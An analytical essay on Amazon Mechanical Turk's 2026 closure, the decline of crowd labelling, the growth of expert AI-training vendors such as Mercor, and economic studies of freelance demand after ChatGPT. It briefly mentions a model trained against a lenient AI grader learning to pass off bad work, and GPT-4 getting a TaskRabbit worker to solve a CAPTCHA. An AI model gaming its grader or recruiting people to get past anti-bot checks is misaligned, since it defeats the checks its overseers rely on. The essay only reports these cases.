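Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in two steps over three months and explained very little about either. On 30 June 2026 its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), moved the platform into "maintenance" along with about 20 other services and features. A service in maintenance takes no new customers and gets no new features, but existing customers can keep using it (Classmethod, *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions*, 2026). New requesters couldn't join after 30 July. Amazon told existing users that the change would not affect them, and AWS promised in *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* to keep working on the platform's security and availability. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*, guessed within days that Amazon would soon retire it.

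On 25 August Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close permanently on 30 September. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Krystal Kauffman, a former worker and organiser on the platform, reports that only a fraction of users saw the banner with the news and that Amazon's email arrived two days later. Most of the workers she came across heard about the closure from each other.

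Workers could not submit answers after 30 September. On the same day, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the company removed Mechanical Turk workers from two AWS tools that had relied on them: SageMaker Ground Truth, which businesses use to get training data labelled, and Amazon Augmented AI, which sends a model's output to people for review.

Five weeks is very short notice by AWS's standards. In early July, AWS had 20 other products with a fixed closing date, and Classmethod's list shows that customers of each had at least a year to leave. Amazon may have thought few customers needed that long, or it may have had an undisclosed reason to hurry.

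### Amazon's reason and the missing numbers

Amazon gave only a one-sentence official explanation on its site: "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close Amazon Mechanical Turk". It did not mention AI. Further down the same page, Amazon still advertised crowd workers for moderating content and removing duplicates, which it described as jobs that people do better than computers. This was probably old marketing copy rather than a considered view, since the page's copyright notice ended in 2018.

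Journalists suggested that Amazon closed Mechanical Turk because of AI. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) linked the closure to AI systems taking over simple data tasks, but gave no figures for the tasks lost. The Next Web pointed to the 2023 estimate that up to 46% of workers had used a language model, but we can't infer from that whether requesters had stopped posting tasks.

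Amazon hasn't published how many workers were still active, how many tasks requesters posted or how much they spent. Its advertised figure of 500,000 workers is old. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a 2019 psychology paper, already referred to a "claimed participant pool" of that size. Kauffman writes, more cautiously, that the platform "once had" more than 500,000 people signed up. The number active in August 2026 could have been a small fraction of that.

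### The data went bad before ChatGPT

The evidence of decline with the clearest dates comes from academics, who had been among the platform's keenest customers. According to figures cited in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025), more than 40% of the articles in two leading social psychology journals in early 2015 included at least one Mechanical Turk study.

For *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023) ran nearly the same survey on the platform four times. Each time, they asked for workers in the United States with at least 95% of their past work approved. They then threw out responses with too many faults, such as wrong answers to reading questions, nonsense in the text boxes or an implausibly fast finish.

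| Date | Responses | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 250 | 2.4% |
| April 2018 | 500 | 5.2% |
| February 2019 | 500 | 12.4% |
| June 2022 | 250 | 88.8% |

In 2013, a researcher who paid every worker would have had to buy barely more than one response to get a usable one. By June 2022, they would have had to buy about nine. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November, so chatbots can't explain the collapse in quality. Marshall and colleagues blamed poor English more than bad faith. Many workers had supposedly passed a filter meant to admit only Americans but couldn't write fluent answers, and some pasted in text from a web search instead.

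The last survey was a single batch that filled in about two hours, so 88.8% may be far from typical. But other researchers noticed problems at around the same time. In *Mechanical Turk*, Gureckis (2021) wrote in June that colleagues were complaining that data had got worse in recent months, and recalled a similar panic about bots in 2018. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* describes a dataset of more than 500 people that its researchers gave up on in early 2022. The sharpest fall probably came between 2019 and 2022.

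Data quality was no better in 2024. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) had to reject 60% of its workers' submissions, even though it admitted only workers with 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Kay gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, people who agreed with one statement usually disagreed with the other. On Mechanical Turk, answers to more than 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, meaning that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. This can happen when many people click the same answer all the way down the page.

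Amazon's approval rate had stopped filtering out poor work. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains that academics are generally expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, so an account could submit rubbish for years and keep a good record.

There were still careful workers on the platform. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) tested workers with a questionnaire that included five easy checks, such as whether a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20% of ordinary workers passed all five, and requiring a 95% approval rate made little difference. At least 90% of workers with Amazon's "Masters" label passed, but of 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk, only one had required the label.

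Those 110 papers also show that bad data hadn't driven all the academics away. The count covers one field and misses papers that don't name the platform in their abstract, title or keywords, so the true number was higher. It can't be compared with the 2015 figure, which was a share of the articles in particular journals. Academics had good reason to leave, and many did, but we don't know how much of its income the platform lost as a result.

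### Rivals and the customers who stayed

Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the worker group Turkopticon, took her first job on Mechanical Turk in 2008 and later worked there full time. She writes in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times, that Amazon had been "quietly divesting for years" and let Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific take more of the market. She had also told CNBC that many workers moved to competing platforms.

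Mechanical Turk workers could lose income without AI playing any part when academics moved their surveys to Prolific. AI's role is less clear when the customers were AI developers. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reports that developers now tend to use specialist vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts. A developer might have stopped buying simple labels because models could produce them, then spent the money on experts elsewhere. In that case, both AI and rival vendors would have reduced demand for Mechanical Turk.

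Pawloski said that some insurance and travel companies still relied on the platform for data work when Amazon announced the closure, and were rushing to replace it. Nobody seems to have published their names, the tasks they posted or the amounts they spent. Their continued use is slight evidence that AI had not already made the platform useless, although a company can also keep an old process for years because nobody has got round to replacing it.

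Pawloski's account is good evidence of what workers saw, but she couldn't see requesters' budgets and often didn't know who the requesters were, because many used pseudonyms. She worked out that one client was probably Google only after saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in one day.

### Signs of neglect

Amazon made the platform much more expensive for academics in 2015 by raising its fee, which had been 10% of the reward. Gizmodo reported that the fee on a typical survey paying out $1,000 rose from $100 to $400. Amazon told Business Insider that the increase would help it keep growing the marketplace and innovating.

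Amazon did make one more push in 2018, promoting Mechanical Turk as a source of training data for SageMaker, its toolkit for building AI models. But workers say few people at Amazon were looking after the platform. Computer Weekly reported that Turkopticon had identified hundreds of unexplained account suspensions, and that suspended workers struggled to reach anyone who could help. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* described workers who couldn't get money they had earned. According to Kauffman, the security system could ban people just for sharing an internet connection with a relative. Amazon was shutting out some honest workers while accounts that submitted nonsense kept their 95% approval rates.

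The rest of the June list also suggests that this was an ordinary clear-out of old machine-learning products, whether people or software did the work. Eight other SageMaker features went into maintenance with the platform, including Debugger and Model Monitor, which are software tools for people who build models. In March, AWS (2026) had also put into maintenance a feature that moderated batches of images automatically.

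Still, Ground Truth and Augmented AI were also on the June list, and Ground Truth Plus, in which AWS managed the labelling for the customer, ended the same day. Amazon seems to have been leaving the human labelling business altogether. Rivals were doing well from managed labelling, so Amazon seems more likely to have given up on a market it had lost than to have found that the work no longer needed people.

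Regulation may also have contributed. The Next Web notes that EU countries had until December 2026 to bring in new rules on platform work, which cover microtask platforms. No evidence connects the rules to Amazon's decision, but complying with them would have added to the cost of keeping Mechanical Turk open.

### How much was AI to blame?

The evidence that AI helped cause the closure is mostly indirect. By 2026 a model could do many of the platform's labelling tasks at least as well as its workers, for a small fraction of the price. Requesters could switch without telling anyone, and some probably did. Other tasks may have ended because they had served their purpose, such as one Pawloski remembers that helped train AI to find brick kilns in satellite images.

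AI probably also made the quality problem worse, since requesters who were already getting nonsense now had to worry about pasted chatbot answers. But the platform's troubles began well before ChatGPT. Most likely, Amazon let the screening deteriorate and academics began to leave, AI developers found better vendors, and language models then took some of the simple work that remained. Nobody outside Amazon can say whether language models took a tenth of the lost business or most of it.

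Amazon could have lost interest in Mechanical Turk without a large fall in demand. If, hypothetically, requesters had still been paying workers $50 million a year, Amazon would have collected $10 million to $20 million in fees. Those fees had to cover payment processing, fraud checks, support and tax forms for workers in scores of countries. A business of that size might satisfy a start-up, but it is very small for Amazon, which takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The closure is therefore weak evidence about AI substitution, and a decision to keep the platform open would not have shown that the workers were safe.

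Amazon could answer most of this by releasing monthly spending by type of task and by requester, with names removed, from about 2015 until Mechanical Turk closed. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern in that spending. No one appears to have published a count of posted tasks that covers those years.

| Main cause | What Amazon's records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Models took the simple tasks | Spending on labelling and transcription drops after 2022, while spending on surveys holds up better |
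| Bad data drove requesters off | Spending drops from about 2019 to 2022, most of all among requesters who had rejected many answers |
| Rivals took the work | Individual requesters stop posting easy and hard tasks at about the same time |
| Amazon stopped investing | Cuts to staff and screening come before the drop in spending |

Even these records wouldn't show where requesters went after they left, so someone would have to ask the largest ones.

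Researchers could start investigating without Amazon's help, because workers and requesters can see their own transaction histories until 28 January 2027. A few hundred donated histories might show which kinds of task declined first. Requesters' histories would be the most useful, because requesters could also explain what they did instead of posting those tasks.

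## Is human data work for AI disappearing or moving to experts?

AI developers still pay for a great deal of human work, but they buy it from different people than before. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits contractors to train and test AI models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Appen, one of the oldest crowd-work companies, saw revenue outside its China division fall 27% over the same six months, according to its *H1 FY26 results* (2026).

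### What developers buy from people now

Workers who label images answer a fixed question about something that already exists, such as whether a photo shows a shoe. Developers now mostly want people to write something new or judge something a model has written.

In a demonstration, a person writes the answer the model should have given, and the model learns to imitate it. In its job listing *Generalists*, Mercor recruits people without a specialism to write prompts and reference answers on everyday questions. A ranking takes less effort because the person only has to say which of two answers is better.

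Experts usually write the scoring guides, or rubrics, for their own field. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each item is worth. Some experts also help build test environments, which are copies of workplace software and files where an AI agent can practise a job. Experts also check finished work for mistakes that an outsider would miss. Mercor asks applicants for its *Compensation & Equity Expert (Total Rewards)* role to catch recommendations that look fine on a slide but would stall in a real company.

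Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from one of Mercor's rivals, shows why a developer would pay for this. Its 50 tax environments contain 1,789 files. In one, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether it is better to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date met the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed.

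A crowd worker comparing two answers to Anna would probably not notice the missing deadline, but a tax accountant would include the deadline in the scoring guide. If, for example, the guide gave two points for the dates and three for the deadline, this agent would score two out of five.

### How AI replaces some of the raters

Rankings from people usually enter training in four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
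2. A person picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%.
4. The developer trains the first model to write answers that get higher scores.

The reward model already saves labour because it can score millions of answers after people have compared thousands of pairs. AI feedback also replaces most of the people in the second step. The developer writes down some principles, such as "choose the answer that is less likely to help someone commit a crime", and a model picks the answer that fits them better. Steps three and four stay the same. When Anthropic introduced a version of this, called constitutional AI, in 2022, a model chose the less harmful answers,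 but people still chose the more helpful ones. People also have to write the principles, choose the prompts and check a sample of the model's choices.

A model grader works in a similar way but follows a scoring guide. Suppose an accountant spends five hours writing a tax problem and its guide, and a model grader then uses the guide to mark 10,000 attempts at the problem. At five minutes an attempt, a person would need 833 hours to mark them all. Ordinary software can mark mathematics with a known answer, or code that has to pass a set of tests, without any rater.

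With synthetic data, a model also writes the examples. It generates many problems and several solutions to each, a program or a grader discards the solutions that fail, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. People supply the first examples and review the solutions that pass.

All these methods can fail when the writer and the checker share a blind spot. For example, the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index tests was far too generous. A developer who trained a model against that judge might get one that is very good at passing off bad work as good. People therefore still have to audit the checkers, though this takes far fewer hours than rating every answer.

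Developers can also get demonstrations without hiring anyone new. In May 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's 78,000 employees that the company was feeding records of their computer use into its models so the models could learn how "smart people use computers" (Common Dreams, 2026).

Some of the ratings that developers buy as human work are produced by AI. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught contractors using AI to rate AI answers. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software partly for this reason.

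### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

On 12 September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 people from the team that labelled and explained data for its chatbot, Grok. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, relying on Business Insider, says this was the company's largest team and the people laid off were generalists. The next day xAI announced it would "immediately" expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) adds that the data team had grown by about 700 people since February.

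This is good evidence that one developer wanted different workers, but weaker evidence that AI had taken over the generalists' tasks, because xAI didn't say who or what would do them. In June 2026, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported that xAI had paused hiring specialists too, though this is a thin report from a minor outlet.

Scale AI gave the most direct explanation when it closed a team of generalist contractors in Dallas in autumn 2025, citing a shift towards expert work. Burnaby House, summarising Business Insider's story, says that demand for generalist tasks fell as chatbots improved. This is what we'd expect if work disappears once models have learned a skill. But according to telecomlive's *ScaleAI, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*, the team had only "over a dozen members", and Scale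 invited them to continue as gig workers on its platform Outlier.

Scale had also lost customers for a reason unrelated to what models can do. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company in June 2025, and Meta's competitors didn't want a supplier so close to it. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that within days OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale.

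At Mercor, the same work seems to have continued at lower pay. In November 2025 the company ended Musen, a project for Meta that had more than 5,000 workers at its peak. It then offered workers a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. A contractor who had worked on both told Business Insider that the tasks were the same (*An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*). Mercor called the information inaccurate but wouldn't say which part.

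If AI had learned to do Musen's tasks, Meta would have had little reason to keep paying people for them. The pay cut of nearly a quarter looks more like the result of having plenty of willing workers. According to one contractor, several of them wanted to boycott Nova but couldn't afford to.

The Covalen case is harder to interpret. Covalen is an outsourcing company in Dublin whose employees do content moderation and AI training for Meta. On 27 April 2026, it told staff that 720 roles were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, The Journal reported. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) reports that the company had about 2,000 workers in Dublin and had announced another 300 redundancies in late 2025.

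The annotators checked the output of Meta's models against the company's rules on dangerous and illegal content. Some had to invent prompts that might trick a model into describing suicide or child abuse. One told Khalili in *‘It’s Undignified’* that the job was "essentially training the AI to take over our jobs", because the model was supposed to copy each decision the annotators made.

Meta more or less agreed, saying that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside vendors. Few buyers of data work have linked AI to smaller orders so openly. Still, the statement was about future rule enforcement, so it explains the moderators' redundancies better than the annotators'. In its own email, Covalen cited only "reduced demand and operational requirements".

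The Communications Workers' Union gave another explanation, that Meta was cancelling contracts to pay for AI investments of up to $135 billion that year. Workers who lose their jobs this way are no better off than those replaced by a model, but this isn't substitution, and Meta might hire annotators again once it had more money to spend.

### Where the money went

On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that the company's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, and Sacra, a research firm, estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October.

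Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Mercor earned about $167 million in June, more than a quarter of its revenue for the half-year. Not all of this was new spending on human data, because Mercor had picked up projects from customers who left Scale.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to documents seen by The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026). That would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive writes that more than five million experts in its network are "getting paid" to train AI (Foody, 2026). If they had all shared the $410 million equally, each would have received about $82 for the six months.

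The number of people with steady work through Mercor must be far smaller than five million. In autumn 2025 Foody put Mercor's average pay at $95 an hour. At that rate, $410 million pays for 4.3 million hours, enough for about 4,100 people to work full time for half a year. At $50 an hour, it would be enough for about 7,900. Most contractors work part time, so more people share the money. In October 2025 Mercor said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid out over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 per contractor.

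Pay varies enormously, even among people the industry calls generalists.

| Work | Hourly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Managed data work in the United States, median | $15 | 2025 |
| Mercor's Nova project | $16 | November 2025 |
| Mercor's Musen project | $21 | Until November 2025 |
| Most of Mercor's contracts for generalists | $40–$70 | 2026 |
| xAI's tutors | $45–$100 | September 2025 |
| Mercor's projects for business operations experts | $90–$120 | 2026 |

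The first row comes from the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. The other rows show hourly rates that companies offered or advertised, not how many hours of work a person gets. Mercor has since stopped accepting new applicants for the listings in the $40–$70 and $90–$120 rows.

Surge AI, Prolific and Handshake, which recruits experts through its academic network, compete with Mercor for parts of this work. All three are private and don't publish accounts as detailed as those required of listed companies. There doesn't seem to be a reliable 2026 total for the industry's spending or the number of people it pays.

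### What happened at an older crowd company

Appen is listed on the Australian stock exchange, so its accounts offer a better view. Its revenue fell from $447 million in 2021 to $233 million in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Appen Limited (ASX:APX)* (2026). Revenue first fell in 2022, by 13%. Almost all of that year came before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have started the decline.

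Since then Appen's revenue has grown in its China division, which includes Japan and Korea, and shrunk in the rest of the company. Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) shows 2025 revenue up 75% in the China division and down 21% elsewhere. In the first half of 2026 the China division's revenue grew another 80%, to $76.2 million. Revenue from the rest of the company fell to $43.7 million, which Appen attributed to "lower volumes from traditional work" that new projects hadn't yet replaced.

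Appen's payments to workers are more informative than its revenue. Its interim report lists $54.3 million in "crowd service costs" for the half-year, up 6% from $51.2 million a year earlier (Appen, 2026). So the crowd as a whole received slightly more money, even after years of better models. But revenue rose 17%, so these payments fell from 50% of revenue to 45%. Spending on project employees rose 66%.

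Part of the gap may come from ready-made datasets, which Appen can resell without paying anyone to make them again. These datasets contributed to the China division's higher profits. The five largest customers also bring in 68% of revenue, so a single lost contract can look like a trend.

Appen's accounts don't show human data work simply disappearing. Western buyers ordered less of the older work while Chinese AI companies ordered more of the newer kind, but the new orders didn't necessarily make up for the lost work for someone who labelled search results in Manila or Nairobi. Appen says its new projects outside China are in speech and search relevance, which are traditional crowd work, as well as in coding, science, finance and robotics.

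### Does automation keep creating new human tasks?

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri argued in *Ghost Work* (2019) that people would always be needed at the edge of what machines can do, because automated services fail on unusual cases. If a ride-hailing app can't match a driver's selfie to the photo on file, perhaps because he has shaved off his beard, it sends both pictures to a crowd worker, who decides whether he can drive. Such decisions become training data, and the software learns to handle more cases. Companies then try to automate something harder, which fails in new ways and needs new people. Gray and Suri call this the paradox of automation's last mile, because the last mile keeps moving as machines advance.

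So far they have been right that new human tasks appear as AI improves. Nobody needed accountants to write scoring guides for AI tax agents when AI couldn't do taxes. But their argument implies only that there will be some new tasks, not that there will be as many hours of work as before or that the people who did the old tasks can do the new ones.

Higher pay makes the lost hours harder to replace. A million dollars in wages buys about 47,600 hours at Musen's $21, but only 10,500 at $95, so spending would have to rise about four and a half times to keep the hours constant. Mercor's revenue has grown by more than that since the end of 2024, but it started from almost nothing and grew partly by taking business from Scale. To find out whether the hours have been replaced, someone would have to add up paid hours across the industry. A first step would be to update Oxford Economics' 2024 estimate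 of the number of US annotators to 2026.

Gray and Suri's picture fits the evidence less well on whether the work stays open to the same people. Most data workers in Egypt, for example, would be unlikely to qualify for a job that requires years of experience with American pay and benefits. Many of the newcomers are professionals who have lost other work. Tangermann mentions an automotive journalist, laid off in 2024, who now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor, and a video editor who captions and rates clips and jokes about training AI to take her job. Native speakers of languages with little text online are a partial exception, because they have knowledge that models lack, whether or not they have a degree.

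Developers may need experts for a long time. Foody points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, all with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model, and that every company also has its own rules and systems. He sells this kind of testing, but there does seem to be a lot of it left to do. Mercor, which is raising money, has given investors a forecast that AI start-ups and large companies will bring in more of its revenue than foundation model makers by 2028.

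However, scoring guides and environments last longer than rankings. A developer can use Anna's tax problem thousands of times, and needs a new one only when models have mastered it or the law changes. The demand for experts therefore depends on how fast developers run out of useful problems and whether models learn to write good ones. If spending on experts fell at several vendors at once while models kept improving, it would strongly suggest that AI had begun to replace experts too. Mercor's revenue so far suggests that this isn't happening.

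AI agents might also become requesters, hiring people for tasks the agents can't do. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4, with some help from researchers, got a worker on the errands platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. This shows that an agent can use human labour, but not that many people earn income from agents. The work might take very little time. If agents needed help with CAPTCHAs as often as in the AgentBay test, a thousand CAPTCHAs would provide at most two hours of work.

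## Did demand for freelance work fall after ChatGPT?

Demand for some kinds of freelance work fell in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most clearly for simple writing and translation. It is harder to say how far demand fell and how much of the fall ChatGPT caused.

Any effect of AI on demand for work should show up on freelance platforms before it appears in ordinary employment figures. A company with a salaried copywriter can't end the contract overnight, and the copywriter also attends meetings and deals with clients, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out. A company that buys one article at a time on Upwork can try ChatGPT and not post the next job. "There is little friction in this marketplace," the economist Xiang Hui told Koziatek (2023) in *Study*. But clients also post fewer jobs when business is bad, so a fall in postings after November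 2022 doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose clients posted 1,000 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT and 720 a month afterwards, a fall of 28%. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, an economist compares writing with work that ChatGPT couldn't do, such as video editing. If video editing posts fell by 10% over the same period, writing posts would probably have fallen by 10% without ChatGPT, to 900. The actual 720 is 20% below 900, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a 20% fall.

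This method, difference-in-differences, depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that posts for writing and video editing would have changed by the same percentage without ChatGPT. Nobody can prove this, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the release. They can also run a placebo test, which uses an earlier, false release date and checks that the method finds no effect.

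The assumption fails if something other than ChatGPT reduces demand for writing more than for video editing at about the same time. The estimate can also be wrong if ChatGPT affects the comparison group. For example, clients might spend the money they save on articles on extra videos, raising the number of posts for video editing to 550. The expected number of writing jobs would then be 1,100 and the estimated fall 35%, even though clients posted the same 720. If chatbots reduced demand for video editing too, the estimated fall would be too small.

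Most researchers do the calculation with logarithms. In the first example, the result is ln(0.72) − ln(0.90) = −0.223. They convert this to a percentage by calculating e^−0.223 − 1, which is −20%. Some skip the last step and report a fall of 22.3%, which makes their results look slightly larger than other researchers'.

### Posts for writing, code and images

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, compared job posts for work they called "automation-prone" with posts for work they called "manual-intensive". Over the first eight months of ChatGPT, demand for the automation-prone work dropped 21% against the manual-intensive work. They used about 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. They classed writing, engineering, and software and web development as automation-prone, and data entry, audio and video as manual-intensive.

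They supported this division with AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The scores are based on Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of AI's abilities.

Demand for writing fell the most, by 30%, followed by software and web development at 21% and engineering at 10%. In Demirci and colleagues' main model, the engineering fall could be due to chance. They also tried two methods that rely less on parallel trends, and with both they estimated an overall fall of about 16%, compared with 21% in the main model.

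With only three categories on each side, the choice of comparison matters a lot. Judging by the reported averages, writing posts in a typical country and week fell by about 39%, data entry by 21%, and audio and video by 7% each. The estimated effect on writing would have been about 34% if video were the only comparison and about 22% if data entry were. With data entry as the only comparison, engineering would have shown no effect.

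The 30% estimate for writing could be too low, if ChatGPT took over some of the data entry, or too high, if some other change reduced demand for both.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, divided 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023 into 1,082 small markets by the skills they required. They compared markets with high AI exposure to those with low exposure, and reported that job posts fell by 22.1%, bids from freelancers by 16.8% and the value of completed contracts by 31.5%. However, they read these percentages directly from logarithmic results. Properly converted, the falls are about 20%, 15% and 27%.

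The fall in contract value matters because many job posts never lead to a hire. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, clients awarded as few as 25% of the jobs they posted. If none of the missing 21% of posts would have led to a hire, freelancers would have lost no work. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that freelancers did lose paid work. Liu and colleagues put the total loss across the exposed markets at about $10 million a year.

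Coding markets shrank about as much as other exposed markets. Some freelancers had moved into programming with ChatGPT's help, which increased competition for the remaining jobs but didn't create more of them.

The two results agree closely, but they probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because both teams may well have studied the same platform. Each team describes a leading platform where freelancers bid for jobs, with just over 2,700 skill tags, and they cover nearly the same two years.

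The two studies disagree about whether image generators reduced demand. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17%, relative to the same comparison group, in the year after image generators became widely available in July 2022. The fall was 13% when they used only data from before ChatGPT's release. Liu and colleagues also tested for an effect of image generators and found nothing statistically significant. One of Demirci and colleagues' alternative methods found almost no effect on 3D modelling, so their 17% estimate is less secure than their result for writing.

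### Which jobs clients stopped posting

The broad category of "writing" covers many jobs, from product descriptions to novels. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, looked at much finer categories, using over three million posts from another platform that they don't name. They sorted the posts into 116 clusters of similar skills and gave each cluster one of three labels, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o:

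- Work is substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do it about as well as an expert.
- Work is complementary if it still needs an expert, but a language model could at least halve the time the expert takes.
- Work is unaffected if a language model gives the expert less help than that.

The researchers labelled only 12 clusters as substitutable, nearly all of them types of writing or translation. They labelled 59 as complementary and 45 as unaffected. They chose the labels in 2024 and tried to judge only what ChatGPT could do at its release. But earlier studies had already reported falls in writing work by then, so hindsight may have influenced some of the labels.

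In the nine months or so after ChatGPT's release, posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to unaffected work. Much of this gap arose because posts for unaffected work rose by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues subtract 17 from 24 and conclude that substitutable posts fell by 7% in absolute terms, but the two changes should be multiplied. Multiplying 1.17 by 0.76 gives 0.89, a fall of about 11%.

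Changes in demand varied widely within writing and translation. Compared with unaffected work, job posts for "about us" pages fell by 59%, those for property writing by 52%, and those for blog writing, the largest affected cluster, by 20%. Posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, while less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew fared better. Posts for fiction and explainer video scripts did not fall significantly.

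del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, give a range of 20% to 50% for falls in substitutable skills. That is a fair description of many individual clusters, but it is easy to mistake for a range of estimates of the average, which was 24%. Two of the five reviewers also worked on the study by Teutloff and colleagues.

Demand fell most for short jobs. Posts for substitutable jobs lasting up to three weeks fell by 25% relative to unaffected work, while the falls for longer jobs were smaller and could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense if clients were using ChatGPT for small, self-contained pieces of text. It also fits Upwork's later statement to investors that AI was reducing contracts of $500 or less.

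Demand for complementary work didn't change significantly overall compared with unaffected work, but there were large rises and falls within the category. Posts for AI-powered chatbots rose by 179% and those for machine learning by 24% or 29% (the paper gives both figures), while posts in some web development clusters fell. Posts that asked for novices rose by about 34% in unaffected work but only about 14% in complementary work, so beginners gained less from the platform's growth in jobs where AI could help.

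Teutloff and colleagues found little sign that the fall in job posts reflected a shortage of suitable freelancers rather than clients needing less work. Compared with unaffected work, applicants per substitutable job rose by about 22%, while the budgets clients offered didn't change significantly.

### Jobs and earnings on Upwork

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracks the job histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. In the five months after ChatGPT came out, freelancers who offered writing, editing or proofreading started 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations.

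These numbers are much smaller than the 30% fall in posts, but the method suggests that the 2% badly understates how many jobs disappeared. Most freelancers start no job in most months, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead. This function behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but not for zeros and ones.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 writers start one job each in a month, and a year later only 108 do, a 10% fall in jobs. The method averages the transformed number of jobs across all 1,000 writers, including the 880 or more who started none that month, so the average falls by only about 0.01. Anyone who reads that as a percentage change will think jobs fell by 1%.

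Hui and colleagues' own breakdown suggests a larger loss. The chance that a writing freelancer started any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they calculate is about 10% of the usual level. Those who did find work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these declines imply a fall of roughly 14% in jobs started.

The 5.2% earnings figure has a similar problem, because measuring earnings in cents instead of dollars would roughly double it. Among freelancers who found work in a given month, earnings fell by 5.1%, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

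Hui and colleagues found nearly identical effects on designers, image editors and artists after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Their jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%. In an earlier version of the paper, which Koziatek described in August 2023, the falls were 3.7% and 9.4%, so the results depend a good deal on how the researchers chose and processed the data.

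The researchers tried six measures of freelancer quality, including past income, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and found that scoring well on any of them did not clearly soften the effect. On some measures, the best freelancers lost more. In a Brookings article, the same researchers suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra.

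That explanation is plausible, but the article states the finding more firmly than the paper, which describes it as only "suggestive". The finding could also result from the method, which doesn't measure true percentages. Freelancers who win jobs regularly have more work to lose, so they could appear worse hit even if everyone lost the same share of their work.

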